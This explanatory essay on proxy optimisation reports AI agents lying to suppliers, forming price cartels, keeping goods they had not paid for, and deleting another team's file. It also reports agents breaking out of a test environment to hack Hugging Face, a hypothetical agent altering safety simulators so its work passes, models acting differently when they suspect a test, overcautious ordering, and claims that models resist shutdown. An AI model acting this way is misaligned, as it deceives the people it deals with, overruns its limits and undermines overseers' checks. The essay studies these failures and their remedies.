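Self-imitation seems to explain most of the printed extracts. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the first good 6, 7, 8 and then 9 units before settling on 10. In another run, GPT-4o mini gave the first good 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 units, and stayed at 0 until the end. In the run that reached 325, the numbers rose in fives. These sequences are easy for a language model to continue, and when one reaches the limit of 10 or 0, the easiest continuation is to repeat it. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini kept harvesting 2, 3, 4 in a cycle while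 the stock stayed at its maximum, so it was repeating a pattern without maximising anything. A general tendency to maximise should also have caused trouble in the task with one target, because that task rewarded consumption in the same way.

Some runs fit this explanation less well. In one, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then consumed irregular amounts (4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6, 8) and ended more than 200 above the target. Showing the models only the current state, without the history, could test the explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks don't strictly require the history, but they supplied it in every run. They also say they are describing behaviour and don't claim to have found the mechanism.

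### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, has models maximise money, a count with no upper limit. The paper on the first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), found that every model had runs that failed. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Models have become much better at the task since then.

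In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its instructions say it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can collude to fix prices.

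The table shows average balances from the solo version alongside conduct that the company reported from either version. The accounts of conduct come mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds |
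| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often, and did not deceive |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier and started cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but did not collude |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
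| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully and never agreed to collude |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. One of Opus 5.5's lies easily meets this test. The model was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

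This is how a proxy can do harm by omission. The balance doesn't measure honesty towards suppliers, and dishonesty led to cheaper stock. The results would strongly support the theory if every model behaved like this and the worst offenders earned the most.

The table doesn't show that pattern. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, while Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 despite its lies and cartels. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Cartels can't explain Opus 5's $11,182 either, because according to TechFeed that figure comes from solo runs, with no rivals to collude with. In an Arena round in July 2026, Opus 5 made only about $7,000 and finished second to GPT-5.6 Sol.

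Most of the reasons Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8's lower profit are ordinary incompetence, not better conduct, although its post is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high and often left the machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less, possibly because it then had to summarise and discard its memory less often. An honest model that avoided these mistakes could have earned far more.

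The Arena does provide clear examples of models exploiting one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), another Ukrainian report, describes a game in which the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management never acted on such reports, though it always replied that it might or might not do so.

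Instructions like these invite ruthless behaviour. According to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, one Arena prompt told models that only the most profitable agents could continue operating and that the others would be shut down. A person told that only the balance counted might also conclude that the employer wanted hard bargaining. So the results are better evidence of how models behave when told that only profit matters than of how they handle an ordinary purchasing job. Even so, the instructions didn't force any model to lie, since GPT-6 Astra faced the same scoring rule.

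The simulation also doesn't test the most worrying part of the theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what happens to omitted features once a proxy is as high as it can go, and no model is close to that point. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average. An honest strategy may be the best way to earn $15,000 but not the best way to earn $60,000.

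### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Few users tell an AI agent that only one number matters, so it is useful to know how often agents cheat at everyday work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports for each of 20 models the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This increased the amount of free space, as requested, but that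 measure didn't count the other team's loss of its file.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these models faced the same scenarios, so the objective alone can't explain the behaviour. Training and ability must account for much of the difference, though the rates don't show how much each contributes. A weaker model may cheat because it can't find an honest solution that a stronger model would find. The two Google models' rates are nearly 55 percentage points apart, so knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's rate.

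Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its conduct wasn't necessarily 78 times as bad, because a run with a harmless shortcut and a run that lost another team's file each count once.

The vending machine's suppliers were simulated, but even when the rate is low, a serious incident can happen with a real target. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

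### When a model recognises the test

A model that treats its situation as a simulation may behave differently from one that takes the consequences to be real, and this can make its conduct look worse. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5's reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run, the same model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Its willingness to deceive simulated customers is therefore uncertain evidence about how it would treat real ones.

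Recognising a test can also make a model too cautious. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent its year in Vending-Bench 2 suspecting that setbacks such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a customer's complaint were part of the test. It recalled details from the original paper, including that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark's published description warns of dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. But because it was reacting to the test, its score is a weaker measure of how well it would run a shop.

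Telling a model that its behaviour is being measured can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

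The same post gives a reason to be careful with low scores. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives both models 4.1%. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating at first looked like an error by the automatic grader because the model's account of its solution sounded honest, but the account didn't match the code. A measure of cheating is itself a proxy, and a model that describes its work misleadingly can score well on it.

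Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models are aware of being tested by examining their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For Opus 5, the figure was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, we can't correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

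Tests with real money avoid part of this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a real bank account for each. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. One, which offered same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

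GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Profit was a poor proxy for skill at running a business over such a short period, because a model could do well by spending very little, and one that spent nothing would have won.

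## What limits the harm from maximising a proxy?

Maximising a proxy does the most damage when the search for high scores is powerful and unlimited. Most remedies therefore either limit the search or change the proxy before the search goes too far.

### Targets and good-enough options

Replacing an unbounded count with a target may not limit the resources a system uses. Bostrom points out in his 2014 book that a system told to make exactly one million paperclips could keep using resources to recount them, like his agent with its 32 paperclips.

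We could tell the system to stop once it is 99.9% sure of the total. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the system would never be certain that it was 99.9% sure, so it might start checking that instead. This objection applies only if being 99.9% sure is the system's goal rather than a stopping rule. A program can halt when a number in its memory reaches 0.999, whether or not the number is right. A deadline also helps. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, no check after midnight can change the outcome. Until then, however, the system still has a reason to use any resources that make success more likely.

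*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the idea of stopping early to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In 1955 he described agents that "satisfice", which means they look for an option that meets an aspiration level instead of the best one. For example, a shopper who satisfices buys the first coat that is good enough. Simon was thinking of people, who can't examine every alternative.

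For a machine, we also have to specify which quantity must reach the level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. But it would be just as content with a one-in-a-billion chance of nine billion paperclips, which also has an expected utility of 9. If we count no paperclips beyond the ninth, that gamble becomes almost worthless, but then the agent needs certainty to reach 9 and goes back to checking endlessly. Keeping that cap and lowering the level to 8.9 avoids both problems.

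Even then, a satisficer doesn't favour an ordinary way of making nine paperclips over an extreme one, such as seizing a steel mill. It might also build a maximiser to do the job, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a target. Its behaviour therefore depends on which options it finds first.

Suppose the foundation that scores library projects reads the proposals in random order and funds the first to reach a set score. As before, true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and one proposal in 1,000 contains a typo that adds as much as a million to its score.

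| Aspiration level | Share of proposals that reach it | Chance that the winner has a typing mistake | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.33% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.0 |

With a level of 2, the foundation reads about 13 proposals and rarely goes wrong, but with a level of 6 it usually keeps reading until it finds a mistake, after about 1,000 proposals. Satisficing works well here only if the level is modest, and only because the proposals arrive in random order from a mostly sound pile.

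### Quantilisation

Quantilisation builds both conditions into the design. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The agent starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 1, the agent imitates the person. As q shrinks, the agent comes closer to maximising the proxy, but it still considers only actions the person might take.

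*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, even if we can't be sure about any particular one, but if we search for the most extreme apple, we might find the rotten one.

The method limits expected harm however badly we design the proxy:

1. Let D(a) be the chance of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantiliser never picks an action outside the top fraction. Inside it, the quantiliser divides each action's chance by q, so that the chances add up to 1. No action's chance therefore exceeds D(a)/q.
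2. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never below zero. The quantiliser's expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its chance.
3. By step 1, that sum is at most the sum of D(a)h(a)/q. This is H/q, where H is the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

If q is 0.01 and H is 0.001, expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. For example, if people cause a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, the quantiliser causes it at most once in ten. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. This version of the bound compares only probabilities, so we don't need a scale for the size of the harm.

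The quantiliser also gets the highest expected proxy score of any strategy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as that limit allows.

The proof assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers actions that can also have hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99.1, so the average action does a net hidden harm of only 0.001. If the harmful 1% scores highest on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does 99.1 units of harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

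The bound also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilisers, warns that correlations between separate decisions can multiply into something worse. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and a person would take each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. The person would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. If each step scores highest on the proxy, an agent that quantilises each decision with q = 0.01 completes the plan every time. If the agent instead ranks whole plans and picks from the top 1%, its chance of completing the harmful plan is at most one in 100 million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and concludes that this is not qualitatively harder to compute than ordinary optimisation.

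Carey tested the method on three simple games with poor proxies. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an agent that maximised the proxy did badly at the real task, and the quantilisers did better. But compared with agents that imitated human players, the quantilisers did clearly better only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. In theory, they should have had the best chance in pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applies. They learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated ideal quantilisers.

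Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, has a similar guarantee. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Developers can use this method to run something like a quantiliser, but how to train one is an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group.

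The main drawback is that the bound applies to good actions too. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore suggests that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be a worthwhile safeguard. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans, which need not hurt performance over shorter periods. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which training language models with such a limit, and with feedback on whether each step seemed a good idea, prevented them from cheating in ways that take several steps.

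The other difficulty is finding a distribution to trust. Records of what competent people do may be good enough for everyday tasks, but there are no such records for tasks that nobody has done before.

### Staying close to the original model

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving a language model away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

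KL = the sum over all actions of P(a) ln(P(a)/P₀(a))

where P₀(a) is the chance of an action under the original model and P(a) is its chance after training. Training then maximises λ times the average proxy score, minus the KL divergence. The number λ measures optimisation pressure. The best policy by this standard multiplies each action's original chance by e^(λr), where r is the action's proxy score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

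Suppose half of a model's plans score 0 and are worth 0, and nearly all the rest score 1 and are worth 1. One plan in a million scores 10 but is worth −10.

| λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | −5.1 |
| 2 | 9.9 | −9.9 |

A little pressure improves the model, but too much makes it choose the bad plan almost every time. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern "Goldilocks' law". They prove in Theorem 3 that some limited amount of pressure can help, however little information the designer supplies. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that are best for an agent with no information, then shifts towards those with higher proxy rewards, subject to a KL penalty. The proof relies on there being some chance that some of the starting policies are really better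 than others.

A very small λ changes average true value by about λ times the covariance of proxy score and true value among the starting policies, so a little pressure helps whenever that covariance is positive. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and it may be tiny if the designer can supply only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce.

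If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, there may be no safe amount of optimisation. A KL penalty grows very little when an extremely rare output becomes slightly less rare, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely the output becomes. Suppose the original model's chance of a score above x is 1/x³, and that very high scores are always errors. The table shows how large the penalty is when the model produces such errors a little more often.

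| Score exceeded | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence | Average score rises by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10³⁶ | 1 in a million | 0.00007 | 1 million |

From each row to the next, the average score rises and the penalty shrinks towards zero. However small λ is, moving further down the table always improves the training objective. Yet 999,999 times in a million, the model in the last row behaves as it did originally, so it is no more useful than before despite its much higher score.

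If scores follow a bell curve instead, the penalty for producing rare, extreme scores outweighs the gain. Producing a score 10 standard deviations above the mean once in 100 outputs raises the average by only 0.1 standard deviations and incurs a penalty of about 0.48. Raising that score to 20 standard deviations doubles the gain but roughly quadruples the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for heavy tails, although the small reward models they examined didn't seem to have them.

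A quantiliser can't exploit rare errors in this way because it limits how much more likely each action can become. In the first row of the table, the errors become ten billion times more likely, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would make them at most 100 times more likely. Carey makes the related criticism that methods which maximise a weighted sum of reward and imitation can suffer arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong.

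Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a different penalty in 2025, the chi-squared divergence. It is the sum of (P(a) − P₀(a))²/P₀(a) over all outputs a, and it penalises making rare outputs common much more heavily. For the three rows of the table, it is about 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴, so the penalty grows far faster than the score. In general, the rise in the average score can't exceed the standard deviation of the original model's scores multiplied by the square root of the divergence. The penalty therefore limits the score whenever that standard deviation is finite, as it is here.

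Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often a policy reaches each situation as well as to what it does there. A driver who steers one degree too far to the left looks almost normal at any moment, but soon leaves the road. Their method still relies on an acceptable original policy and on a proxy that correlates with true reward under that policy.

Developers can also stop training before the proxy reaches its maximum, but it is difficult to know when. In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed a rule for designers who don't know the true reward but can put an upper limit on the angle between its direction and the proxy's. In Neth's example, the proxy is happiness alone, while true utility is happiness plus beauty. With happiness on one axis and beauty on the other, the two objectives point in directions 45° apart. Any step within 45° of the proxy's direction is therefore within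 90° of true utility's, so it can't reduce true utility.

Starting with happiness and beauty both at 2, we can at first raise happiness without losing beauty, which is a step at 0°. Once happiness reaches 4, the budget runs out, and each further small gain in happiness lowers beauty by about four times as much. That is a step at 76°, so under the rule we stop. True utility is then 6, the highest it reaches on this path. The rule can also make us stop too soon, since it is based on the worst objective within the limit and the real one may be closer to the proxy. To find the limit, the designer also needs to know roughly how the omitted features trade off against the measured ones.

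### Changing the proxy

Neth considers whether we could avoid choosing a proxy by requiring only that a system's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He points out that this guarantees only that the system maximises some utility function, which it could do while killing everyone.

Another approach is to keep replacing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as how much true utility changes when we spend slightly more on it. At each stage, their proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the others stay fixed. Resources then move from a feature where they do little good to one where they do a lot.

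Suppose a library's true utility is the sum of its loans, classes and events, each measured in suitable units. Each additional unit of any of them costs twice as much as the one before, and the budget limits 2^loans + 2^classes + 2^events to at most 22.

| Features in the proxy | Loans | Classes | Events | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Loans and classes | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2 | 8.34 |
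| Classes and events | 3.17 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 8.57 |
| Loans and events | 2.95 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 8.61 |

The best possible total is 8.62. Every proxy in the table omits a feature, and a director who kept maximising any one proxy without holding the omitted feature fixed would reduce that feature to its minimum. Changing the proxy each time avoids this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best state if their compactness condition holds.

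Neth objects that we use a proxy because we lack the information this method requires. We would have to measure every feature, since any of them might enter the proxy at some stage. We would also have to know how true utility responds to each feature and keep the omitted ones fixed, which is difficult if we can't measure them. Neth also rejects the assumption of compactness, which the proof relies on.

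The method doesn't need a cardinal scale. If we replace true utility with its logarithm or any other smooth, strictly increasing transformation with a positive slope, all the sensitivities in a given state change by the same factor, so the same features still have the highest and lowest sensitivities. But we do need to know how much of one feature makes up for the loss of another, which Hicks and Allen used to explain demand. We need to know this in every state we pass through, and few councils could say it about their libraries.

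Using several proxies at once takes less information. Suppose two clerks score each proposal for the foundation, each makes a typing mistake in one proposal in 1,000, and the foundation uses the lower score. If their mistakes are independent, only one proposal in a million has a mistake in both scores. Using several proxies works well for errors that differ between them, but not for a feature that all of them omit.

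A capable system may also corrupt the additional measure. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent does well on both measures while making a catastrophic blackout more likely.

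Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could instead keep learning what its designer wants while it works, by receiving feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of and observing its environment. The designer then wouldn't have to prepare for every outcome in advance. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to future research.

### Stopping when things get worse

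Neth discusses a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". We choose the best proxy we can, maximise it for a while and stop if true utility starts to fall. Then we look for a better proxy and start again.

This strategy requires only an ordinal judgement. In the example of happiness and beauty, we have to notice that going from 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty to 4.17 and 1 makes things worse, but we don't have to know that it lowers true utility by 0.83. Someone who denies that value comes in amounts can therefore use the strategy, and nobody needs to measure beauty separately.

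Neth admits that the strategy may never find the best state, and that things may get worse as soon as we begin. He also doubts that we can always tell whether true utility is rising or falling. A library that saves money on repairs may look better for years before the roof leaks. Even if we notice a decline, we may not know its cause. A flood could make a town worse off while a policy was helping, and an economic boom could hide a policy's harm.

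Judgements that are only ordinal can also leave some states unranked. If a change brings much more happiness and somewhat less beauty, the new state may be incomparable with the old one, leaving it unclear whether to stop. A cautious rule would continue only if the new state is at least as good, but would miss some changes that a fuller understanding of value would favour.

The strategy also works only if harm appears gradually. In the table of optimisation pressures, average true value is still above its starting level when λ is 1, but at 1.5 it is −5.1. A designer who checked the results at 1 and then at 1.5 would discover the problem only after the damage was done. Deliberate manipulation is even harder to catch. *Embedded Agency* notes that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and that a system's own optimisation may produce adversaries only once it is powerful enough.

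Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, though laws or institutions may keep a failing target in place. For AI, the strategy also depends on people being able to switch a system off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. But he thinks getting systems to accept shutdown is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.
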